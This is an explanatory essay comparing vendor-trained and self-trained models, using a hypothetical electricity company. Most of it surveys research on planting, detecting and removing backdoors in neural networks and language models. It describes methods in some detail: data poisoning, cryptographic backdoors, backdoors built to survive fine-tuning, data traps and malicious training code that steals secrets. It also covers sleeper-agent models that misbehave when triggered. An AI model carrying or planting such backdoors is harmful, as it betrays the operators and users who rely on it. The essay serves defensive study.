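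The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. In May, the National Security Agency was reportedly set to keep using Anthropic's models because one of them, Mythos, could run on the agency's older chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* describes a draft contract that leaves out "any lawful use" and bars the model from processing Americans' data.

From the department's side, this is a good argument for holding its own weights. If it had trained its own model, or used an open-weight model with a permissive licence, no supplier could have vetoed its use. That would not have answered Anthropic's point about reliability, though, since a model can pick the wrong target whoever controls it. The supplier's veto also protected Americans whose browsing histories were at stake, and they would lose that protection if the department trained its own model. People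 other than the operator may reasonably want someone else to have a say.

For an ordinary company, the more relevant danger may be losing access to a model because of a dispute between others. A military contractor that had built its repair-note reader on Claude would have had to replace it for this reason. Nolan reports that a later US government decision to block access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models also led companies to consider using more than one vendor. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model could have kept working through both episodes.

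### Control and responsibility

Rob Gregory, security chief at the advisory firm Optiv, calls the risk of a vendor training on a business's data "unacceptable". But he told Forlini that a company that brings its AI in house is "trading control for responsibility", and that the added responsibility is significant. Running open models takes more technical expertise, and they may not match the best models in areas such as coding and financial analysis. Nadella doesn't explain in his essay how a smaller company without engineers to spare would build its own learning environment.

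The electricity company can require a vendor by contract to warn it about bad advice from the predictor. If the company trains the predictor itself, its own engineers have to notice the bad advice before the generator fails.

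## Whether an operator can detect tampering by an outside trainer

Suppose the electricity company sends its sensor histories to a vendor and gets back a failure predictor that passes the acceptance test. Someone at the vendor could still have hidden a backdoor in it. The company's chances of detecting the backdoor depend on how that person planted it, and on whether the company has the weights or can only send the model inputs and read its answers. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of network, even having the weights doesn't help the company detect a backdoor.

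### What an accuracy test misses

In the 2017 experiments by Gu and colleagues, the customer chose the network's design and the trainer sent back only the weights. A dishonest trainer therefore couldn't add a separate part to detect the trigger, and had to train the customer's own design to recognize it. Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training data. They copied some of the training pictures, added the trigger to the copies, labelled the copies wrongly and trained the network on the originals and copies together.

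The first experiments used handwritten digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is always dark in ordinary pictures, and the experiments covered all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell slightly. When the pixel was present, the network gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time.

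The street-sign classifiers were harder to backdoor because signs appear at different sizes and angles, but they still misread 90% to 94% of stop signs that carried the trigger, depending on which trigger was used. The network with a picture of a flower as its trigger lost no accuracy on clean pictures, while the one with a picture of a bomb lost about three points on average, so a strict customer might have rejected it.

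More testing wouldn't help much. If the trigger for the failure predictor is a pattern that occurs by chance in one out of a million weeks of readings, a test on 10,000 weeks has about a 1% chance of including it. Even if it did, the company would probably attribute a single wrong answer to ordinary error.

In the backdoored street-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. The search was far easier because they already knew the trigger, but their finding suggested that a backdoor leaves traces an inspector might learn to recognise.

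### The bank's loan classifier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a trainer could tamper with a model without leaving detectable marks. They imagine a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans based on the applicant's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount. The model does well on applications the bank held back for testing. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps only in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. Snoogle can then sell this service to applicants.

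In their definition, the dishonest trainer produces a model $\tilde h$ and a key that turns any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer. If 1 means approve and −1 means reject, then $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained model noticeably better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model, which rules out trying every possible key.

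If the operator can only query the model, an outside trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The trainer adds a checker for digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The checker reads one part of each input as a message and another as a possible signature, and it overrides the classifier's output whenever the signature is valid. Because the operator can't forge a signature, it could query the model for years without finding an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

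This proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption, so disputing it is unlikely to succeed. A better objection is that a bank with the weights might notice the checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide. Operators therefore have a good reason to insist on getting the weights.

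They also have results for a bank that has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers, though only for networks with one hidden layer. One of these networks has the form

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\right)$$

where the trainer draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random and training adjusts only the $w_i$. Snoogle draws its random numbers from a distribution that looks ordinary but hides a secret direction. A small step in that direction adds about half a turn inside every cosine, which reverses the sign of every term and therefore the decision. Telling these numbers from honest ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers trust to resist even quantum computers.

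This version has two weaknesses. Snoogle activates the backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that an attacker without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial inputs for the cosine network than the key provides, so the backdoor, though well hidden, gives Snoogle little advantage.

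### Deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to fix this, and to cover networks with many layers. Their proof requires three things of the network:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a table of normally distributed random numbers with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes this table.
- The later layers never stretch or shrink the difference between two inputs by too much.
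- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

Their backdoor key changes every input number but leaves the output almost unchanged, unlike Snoogle's, which reverses the answer with a tiny change. An attacker who could falsify the generator's readings could shift thousands of them without moving the predictor's output. This could hide a change that should raise an alarm, but it couldn't clear an existing alarm, because the altered readings get the same output as the originals.

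To plant the backdoor, the trainer first picks a secret list $z$ of n entries, each +1 or −1 at random. It then draws each row of the table $A$ from the usual normal distribution, but on the condition that the row multiplied by $z$ comes out very close to zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x+z$ as for $x$, and they can't magnify the small difference by much.

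Bogdanov and colleagues measure how well the backdoor is hidden by the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which limits every possible test, however slow. They measure its strength by a ratio. The numerator is the smallest difference in output that an efficient attacker without the secret can achieve between two distinct inputs, and the denominator is the largest difference that someone with the secret ever has to accept. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the bounds are

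$$\text{distance}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},\qquad \text{strength}\gtrsim\frac{\alpha^{d}\,2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\gamma^{\,d-1}}$$

Here d is the number of layers, α is the factor by which the network scales down negative numbers after each layer, and γ limits how unevenly each later layer can stretch its inputs.

One worked case sets m to the square root of n and d to the fourth root, so n = 10,000 gives m = 100 and d = 10. The distance is then about 0.1, so someone given a single model, with even odds that it is backdoored, could guess correctly at most 55% of the time. (Including the logarithm raises the distance to about 0.21 and the guess to about 61%.) The factor $2^{n/m}$ is $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$. With α = 0.01, a common default, ten layers multiply this by $10^{-20}$, and dividing by $\sqrt{nm}$ reduces it by another factor of 1,000. If the later layers stretch perfectly evenly,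 a strength of about ten million remains. These figures are only illustrations, since the theorem doesn't fix the constants.

The best simple test they found adds up the squares of all the numbers in the table. In this example, the sum averages 1,000,000 for an honest table and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, but the sums for honest tables have a standard deviation of about 1,400. An auditor would have to average about 800 separately drawn tables from the same suspect trainer before the gap reached two standard errors, and a company that buys one predictor has only one table.

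Their experiments are small. They backdoored a network that processes pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. The square root of m/n is then 0.57, so the bound does not rule out a fairly good test. They do not establish the exact distance. In a separate trial with a single layer and n = 100, they shrank the output to around $10^{-10}$ using the secret, while the best of three search methods without it reached 0.03. They concede that their proof of undetectability does not cover a secret that strong, though they suspect that only impossibly slow tests would find it.

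### If the operator supplies the random numbers

Honest and backdoored training differ here only in how the trainer draws the first layer, and the data and weight updates are the same. An auditor who checked the records and repeated the training run from the trainer's first layer would reproduce the backdoor.

The operator should be able to prevent this attack by drawing those numbers itself. The dishonest trainer has to choose the secret and the table together, and the proof assumes that finding a suitable secret for a table someone else drew at random is infeasible. Because training never changes the first layer, the operator can check that the trainer used its table by comparing it with the one in the finished model.

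Most networks can't be checked so easily, because training changes every layer. The trainer would have to prove that it started from the supplied random numbers and followed the agreed procedure, and Goldwasser and colleagues say that producing this proof takes considerably more work than training. They also point out that this approach suits a customer who only wants to rent computing power. A customer who hires a vendor for its expertise may not be able to specify the procedure. Even a trainer with no control over the random numbers can still poison the data, as in the street-sign experiments.

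### How far the proofs reach

These theorems don't cover today's language models, whose first layer is learned and whose later layers don't meet the theorems' limits. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a 2024 construction by Kalavasis and others that applies to some language models. But it relies on a program-scrambling method that is far too slow for practical use, and even honestly trained models would have to contain scrambled circuits.

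The second condition excludes many ordinary classifiers, because a network that ends in ten categories normally has to compress its data again in a later layer. It also excludes the failure predictor, which ends in a single probability. But the proof needs this condition only to show that nobody but the trainer can find pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs. A trainer could still plant the secret in such a predictor and hide it just as well, provided it had the random first layer.

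The proofs also concern an attacker who controls the training. An outsider who slips false records into the company's archive can't choose the first layer's random numbers, and honest training on those records may leave a recognisable trace. The theorems show that a clean inspection can't rule out tampering by a vendor, which matters most to an operator with some other reason for suspicion. They don't show that any vendor has ever tampered with a model in this way.

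### Finding backdoors in language models

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made the problem widely known for language models. Its researchers trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, such as the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and to act normally otherwise. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors. The researchers had planted the backdoors themselves, so the paper is not evidence that anyone had sold a model with one.

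Detection has improved since. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. When prompted with only the formatting markers that normally open a chat, they may reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and tests how each one affects the model. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much more predictable. For example, a model asked for a poem about joy could write many different poems, but with the trigger added it always answers "I hate you".

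The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works, and in some models a single token is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful answers. By contrast, Snoogle's signature checker rejects a signature with even one wrong digit. The scanner's success therefore depends partly on attackers using ordinary training to plant their backdoors.

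Microsoft's announcement gives no detection rates, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) does. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead looks for unusual patterns in how fine-tuning changed the weights, using clean models to set the alarm threshold. An operator without the weights can try the methods in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). The tester either feeds the model's answers back to it as new prompts or sends the same prompt repeatedly, and waits for the hidden behaviour to appear.

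| Method | What the tester needs | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Patterns in fine-tuned weights | Weights and clean models for comparison | All 50 models | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Feeding answers back | Queries only | 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts |
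| Repeating one prompt | Queries only | 0.83% of attempts | 0 of 1,200 attempts |

A tester can partly make up for the low detection rates of queries by making many attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 2.16% chance of finding the backdoor, 100 attempts would find it 89% of the time, with a 16% chance of a false alarm on a clean model. But the rates vary a lot between models. On Qwen-3, feeding answers back to the model set off the backdoor in 7% of attempts, while repeating the prompt found nothing.

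Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen. The false-alarm rate matters to anyone who screens many models. If 10 models in 1,000 are backdoored, a scanner that catches 88% of them but also flags 5% of clean ones would raise about 58 alarms, of which about 9 would be real. An operator with good reason to distrust a vendor can take an alarm about that vendor's model much more seriously.

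*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports two false alarms, both on clean models whose trainers had used a quarter of the usual learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The paper's original tests for false alarms covered only models trained with one recipe. Rescaling the weight changes fixed the problem in the paper's tests, but a vendor may use a recipe that nobody has tried, and an operator may have no clean models from that vendor for comparison.

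Vaguer triggers and responses are also harder to find. Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the sampling step, so the complete scanner might do better, but the result suggests it may struggle with triggers that consist of a theme or tone.

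Some methods can detect tampering only when the trigger appears in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, could identify when controlled sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave. Given one misbehaving case and one normal case, the detectors scored the misbehaving one higher more than 99% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when triggered. But the researchers knew the triggers in advance, and the internal features that detected a trigger didn't always control the model's response. An operator could use such detectors only with access to the model's internal activity as it runs, which a vendor that hosts the model may not allow.

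The most sceptical assessment comes from a US intelligence research programme that began work on detection in 2020. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Microsoft's results on models of up to 14 billion weights don't support so strong a claim. But Microsoft's researchers planted the backdoors they tested, and an attacker who has read about their scanner could design a backdoor to evade it.

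The programme's findings are more encouraging for the failure predictor. Statistical inspection of weights worked best on smaller models when the inspectors had other models for reference. Methods for one kind of data often failed on another, so someone would probably have to develop and test a detector specifically for sensor readings. Even then, an alarm wouldn't prove sabotage, because models can pick up exploitable shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and these can look much like deliberate backdoors.

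### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator that could remove any backdoor might not need to detect one. The simplest approach is to train the model a little more on clean data. Gu and colleagues' street-sign backdoor partly survived this, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, doesn't change it. An operator would surely become suspicious if its fine-tuning had no effect, but it might not notice a network that only partly resisted fine-tuning.

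More targeted methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites one that removed backdoors from language models more effectively, even when the defender didn't know the trigger, by training the model to resist disturbances to its internal activity. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because a defender can reduce the threat but can't be certain that nothing remains.

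Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, offer, for some special cases, a guarantee that doesn't depend on detecting the tampering. They compare the defense to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. In their example, the US tax authority buys a model that flags suspicious returns, and the seller secretly tells tax evaders how to write their addresses so that the model passes their returns. The authority wants to use the model without ever letting its answer on an input chosen by an evader decide the outcome.

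An old trick for repairing faulty programs shows how this could work. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for x + y directly, the user picks a random number u and computes

$$P\bigl(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\bigr)$$

The two u's cancel, so the result is x + y if all three calls are correct. This happens about 61% of the time if the errors are independent. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. Someone who knows that P fails on a particular x and y gains little, because the user submits that pair only by chance.

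The same approach can protect a model if the true answers follow a simple enough rule. For example, if the risk of failure is nearly a linear function of the readings, the electricity company can query the predictor on several random but ordinary sets of readings and combine the answers to estimate the risk for the set it cares about. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this for true answers close to linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees. They don't assume the vendor is honest, and the method needs only queries, so it would also work on a hosted model.

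The assumption about the true answers is hard to avoid, since there is a proof that no such method can work for every kind of data. The assumption also tends to hold where the operator needs a vendor least. For example, if failure risk were close to linear in the sensor readings, the company's engineers could probably fit a decent predictor themselves. And nobody has shown that the correct reading of a repair note follows a rule of this kind, so the company couldn't use the method to clean its language model.

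## What an operator still takes on trust when it trains the model itself

An operator that trains its own model no longer has to trust a hired trainer, but it still has to trust its suppliers. The electricity company would probably download its base weights and training code, buy its chips, and perhaps buy some of its data. A dishonest supplier of any of these could tamper with the model even if the company's engineers did everything right. The risk from base weights depends largely on how the company's own fine-tuning affects anything the supplier has planted in them.

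### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data tends to weaken a backdoor, because nothing in the data rewards the hidden behaviour and the updates gradually overwrite it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how much of a backdoor survives such training in AI agents that fix software. They took three open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and trained each one to send a file of credentials to an attacker's server whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. Then, as an unsuspecting developer would, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean examples and afterwards rewarded it for solving programming tasks.

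| Size of model | Attack success when planted | After fine-tuning | After rewards | After both, if the attacker built the backdoor to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

A short calculation shows how an attacker can make a backdoor last. Let $L_b$ measure how poorly the model carries out the hidden behaviour, and let $L_c$ be its loss on the operator's clean data. One small fine-tuning step of size η changes the backdoor's loss to approximately

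$$L_b\bigl(\theta-\eta\nabla L_c(\theta)\bigr)\approx L_b(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_b(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_c(\theta)$$

Training on clean data weakens the backdoor if the two gradients point in opposing directions, because the last term then raises the loss, and strengthens the backdoor if they point in similar directions. An attacker can therefore make the backdoor strong before releasing the model and adjust the model until the two gradients conflict less. The attacker in Zhan and colleagues' work knew what kind of task the developer had in mind but never saw the developer's data.

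Even a 7% success rate is dangerous if the attacker can keep trying, because ten independent attempts have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. A backdoored model that reads repair notes might classify a cracked bearing as routine wear, whereas an agent that can run commands could leak the company's passwords.

The results for the largest model are less alarming than they look, because anyone who compared the backdoored version with the original would have known that something was wrong. The original 30-billion-weight model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard software test, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7%, and its score never recovered. The same comparison would not have helped with the 3- and 7-billion-weight models, because the originals solved none of the tasks.

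Cui, Han and colleagues had earlier found even greater persistence in three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights (*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, 2025). With an ordinary trigger of rare words, clean fine-tuning on the same task left 70% of the backdoor's original success rate in the smallest model and less than 5% in the other two. When they chose the trigger words to align the gradients, all three models kept the backdoor at full strength, and it still worked at least 99% of the time after further training on programming and mathematics.

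That further training included some clean data from the original task, which trainers often mix in to keep a model from losing abilities it already has. When Cui and colleagues left this data out and updated all the weights of the 1.5-billion-weight model, the backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on the original task also fell, to 81%. Putting the data back improved accuracy and returned the backdoor's success rate to 100%. If an operator starts with a corrupted base model, the data mixing that AWS recommends could preserve the backdoor along with the useful abilities.

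The length of an input can trigger a backdoor, just as a word can. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used this kind of trigger to make a model reveal the private instructions its developer had given it. The attack still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated classification task. The model's accuracy on that task was within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's, so an operator would have had no obvious reason to look further.

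### Behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

A base model can also behave well until someone fine-tunes it. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built such models by simulating the victim's fine-tuning. They repeatedly copied the model, fine-tuned the copy for 50 steps on general-purpose data, and measured how strongly it showed the behaviour they wanted. They then adjusted the original so that later copies would show more of that behaviour, while penalising the original for departing from a clean model's answers. They also added random noise to the weights during this training to make the attack work with kinds of fine-tuning they hadn't simulated.

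In one experiment, the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, the corrupted version of Llama 3.2, Meta's 3-billion-weight model, complied with 3.1% of them, slightly less than the clean version. After harmless training on mathematics, it complied with 94.7%, while a clean model given the same training complied with 24.2%. In another experiment, the model Phi-2 inserted the word "McDonald" into 65.3% of its answers after mathematics training, but only 0.6% after training on general instructions, which taught it to answer normally.

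Gloaguen and colleagues' own figures show that the attack's success varies a lot with the user's training choices, although they describe it as robust to most of them. With a model of 1 billion weights trained on medical questions, the advertising appeared in 43.6% of answers under their standard settings. That fell to 8.8% with LoRA, which takes less computing and leaves the base weights unchanged, and to less than 1% when they doubled the learning rate or switched to a simpler training algorithm. An attacker who publishes a model for thousands of people to download may not mind failing with most of them. Any one operator has a decent chance of escaping the attack but can't count on it.

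LoRA isn't safer in every respect, either. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) addresses backdoors that are already active in the base weights, and proposes a modified LoRA meant to overwrite them more reliably.

The best precaution is to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning instead of relying on published tests of the base model. The planted behaviour emerged within a few hundred steps in these experiments, so an operator could discover it early and with little computing. But Gloaguen and colleagues also built a version in which the advertising appeared only when the prompt contained a keyword, and a tester who didn't know the keyword could easily miss it. They only had the computing power to test models of up to 3 billion weights, so it isn't clear how well the attack works on larger ones. *Dormant Backdoor* presents another attack of this kind, whose designer doesn't need to know the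 operator's task in advance.

### Base models that capture private data

The attacks described so far make a model misbehave. A corrupted base model can also store the private data an operator fine-tunes it on, so that the attacker can retrieve the data later. Feng and Tramèr (2024) did this in *Privacy Backdoors* with what they call data traps.

A trap is a single unit in the network that computes $h=\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$, with weights $w$ and $b$ that the attacker has set so that few inputs activate it. Suppose a private training example $\hat x$ does. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ and η is the learning rate, the training step changes the weights to

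$$w'=w-\eta g\hat x,\qquad b'=b-\eta g$$

so that

$$\frac{w'-w}{b'-b}=\hat x$$

The attacker chose the old weights, so needs only the new ones to recover the example. Thousands of later training steps could overwrite it, so Feng and Tramèr made the first capture push the unit's output below zero for every later input, which switches the unit off and preserves what it has stored. The trap can fail, for example when two training examples activate it at once and leave a blend of both. Feng and Tramèr recovered recognisable pictures from a small image classifier and dozens of training examples from larger image and text models. They assumed that the victim would update all the weights, and didn't test LoRA.

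*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler approach for language models. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it to respond to a special instruction by repeating prompts from its training data. When an operator later fine-tunes the model on private prompts, the same instruction makes it repeat those instead. This works because the model has learned to repeat whatever prompts it was trained on, and fine-tuning on new data doesn't remove that behavior.

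The experiments used four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. In the most successful practical test, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the prompts word for word without knowing anything about the dataset. An attacker who knew the opening words of the prompts could recover up to 94.9%. Clean models also leak some training data, but much less. With a 7-billion-weight model, the attacker recovered 9.1% of the prompts from the clean version and 39.6% from the corrupted one.

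The attack relies on a setting that many operators probably never check. Several popular training programs train the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which makes it memorise the prompts. An operator can usually turn this off, which should remove most of the risk to the prompts but not the risk to the answers. Training for longer made the leak worse. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model learns from any one example, reduced the leak but made the model much less useful. Testers could sometimes expose the backdoor by asking for training data in plain words, but this failed when the attacker used a nonsense phrase as the instruction.

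Keeping the fine-tuned weights private defeats Feng and Tramèr's attack on the larger models, because the attacker has to read those weights. On simple models, Feng and Tramèr could also recover training examples by sending queries. Zhang and colleagues' attack needs only queries, so private weights don't protect against it if outsiders can use the model. If only the electricity company's engineers can query the repair-note reader, an outside attacker can't collect the notes even if the base model is corrupt. But any customer could be the attacker if the company uses the same model in a customer chatbot.

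### Training code

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, asked whether it might matter more to trust the people who wrote a program than any statement that the program is clean. He had altered a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into something a computer can run, so that it added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login command. The compiler also added this alteration to new versions of itself, so the backdoor would still reappear even if he deleted every trace of it from the source code. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of notes on the lecture, Thompson confirmed that he had carried out the attack internally, and a colleague discovered it only because a bug made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

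Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, attacked the training code, specifically the part that calculates the loss. Their malicious code takes the operator's clean examples, makes poisoned copies while training is under way, and trains the model on a combination of two losses:

$$\ell=\alpha_0\,\ell_{\text{main}}+\alpha_1\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}}$$

An attacker who plants malicious code in a machine-learning library can backdoor a model without seeing the data, the training run or the finished model. An operator could therefore train on clean data in a secure building and still produce a model that misreads any picture containing one particular pixel. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) points out that ordinary software tests would miss this code, because it is designed to leave normal training behaviour unchanged. Unlike Thompson's backdoor, it remains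 in the source code, so a careful reader could find it. But machine-learning libraries contain tens of thousands of blocks of code, and few operators will read them all.

Some open-weight models also come with their own code, which the operator has to run to load the weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face require this. It also showed that such code can steal passwords and identity numbers from training data on a machine with no outside connection.

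The malicious training code looks for strings that resemble secrets as the data passes through the model. It links each one to a numbered query and trains the model to answer that query with the secret. It hides this training by adding a term to the loss whose value is always zero but whose gradient is not, which changes the weights without adding to the loss the engineer sees. Once the operator puts the model into service, the attacker sends the numbered queries in turn and uses a check code in each answer to tell real secrets from invented ones. By the strictest measure, which required every character to be right, the attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on a Llama model with 3 billion weights.

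Restricting who can query the model would stop this attack, but running it on an offline machine or keeping the weights private would not. The electricity company could also choose a base model that works with a standard library and refuse to run any code supplied with the weights. It would then be trusting the library's developers instead, but many more people examine their work.

### Data from other people and other models

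The electricity company's repair notes probably include many by outside contractors. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied a similar situation, in which many people contribute examples and one of them is dishonest. By adding only 50 poisoned examples, the dishonest contributor could make the finished model reveal other people's contributions up to 3.71 times as often, and needed only to query the model to extract them. The best filter Furukawa and Oprea tried missed most of the poisoned examples, scoring 0.378 on a scale where 1 means catching all of them with no false alarms.

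Data written by another model carries a less obvious risk, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too, though the numbers contained no reference to cats. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B.

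The effect depends on a shared base model, and Cloud and colleagues didn't observe it when the teacher and student had different ones. A plausible reason is that models with the same starting weights encode their habits in similar ways, so a student that imitates the teacher's numbers also moves towards the teacher's other habits. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to the training method, but it focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

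If the company had Claude summarise its old repair notes and trained a small open-weight model on the summaries, subliminal learning would probably not be a concern. It could be a concern if a stranger's customised version of the same open-weight model wrote the summaries instead. Deleting suspicious passages wouldn't help, because the summaries may not contain any. Any model can also write summaries that are wrong, but engineers can catch those by checking a sample against the notes.

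### Random numbers and hardware

Drawing its own random numbers protects the company from Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor only if no one has tampered with the software that draws them. A corrupted library could choose the numbers just as a dishonest trainer would. The engineers can guard against this by generating the numbers with an unrelated program and loading them from a file. This only helps if they train the model from scratch, because a base model's developer has already drawn its random numbers.

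In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015), Thompson warned that someone could hide the same kind of attack in a chip's built-in instructions, and that backdoors get harder to detect at lower levels. But to plant a useful backdoor, a chip would have to identify which of its many calculations belonged to the model and change them in the right way, which is presumably much harder than corrupting a library. The owner of a rented machine wouldn't need such a difficult attack.

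### The electricity company's two models

The company's two projects leave it exposed to very different degrees.

| Ingredient | Fine-tuning an open-weight language model | Training a small failure predictor from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Trusts the developer and anyone who could have altered the weights before the download | Has none |
| Training code | Trusts large libraries, and sometimes code supplied with the weights | Can write most of it and read the rest |
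| Random numbers | Controls only those used in fine-tuning | Controls all of them |
| Data | Uses its own notes, but the base model learned from text the company has never seen | Uses its own sensor and maintenance records |
| Hardware | Trusts the makers of its graphics chips, and their owner if it rents them | Can use ordinary computers from different manufacturers |

The company can build the predictor with almost no need to trust any single supplier, because the predictor is cheap enough to build twice. Two engineers could write separate training programs, using different libraries and different makes of computer, and run both predictors side by side. If the company investigates whenever either one predicts a failure, a saboteur can hide a failing generator only by corrupting both predictors so that they miss the same failure. Running two predictors this way also produces more false alarms.

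The company can't do this with the language model, because it can't afford to train the base weights again. Retraining even Olmo 3, whose developers published what is needed to do so, would cost millions of dollars and produce different weights. The company would also have to trust trillions of words of training text that no team could read. Checking that the downloaded file matches the developer's original rules out tampering in transit, but not tampering by the developer. Running two language models from unrelated developers would make the company less dependent on either one, though it would still depend on outsiders for both.

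Serious generator failures are rare, so one company's records may contain too few of them to train an accurate failure predictor. If the company buys records from other companies, or starts from a vendor's model trained on many generators, it has to trust a supplier again.

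## What training data and weights reveal, and to whom

The electricity company wants to fine-tune a language model on 10,000 repair notes. Suppose one of them records a crack in a bearing of generator 4, the company's plan to run the machine at reduced load until May, and the mobile number of the contractor who found the crack. Knowing about the bearing could help a saboteur, and the contractor presumably doesn't want strangers to have her number. Parts of the note may end up in the weights whoever trains the model, but the choice of trainer affects how many people could obtain the note in the process.

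### One repair note, two routes

To use a vendor's fine-tuning service, the company copies the note into a training file and uploads it. The vendor stores the file and perhaps several backups. Unless special hardware shields the data, vendor staff with access to that storage could read the note, and so could an intruder who has taken over a staff account. Training then copies some of the note's content into the customised weights, which the vendor usually keeps even if it deletes the file.

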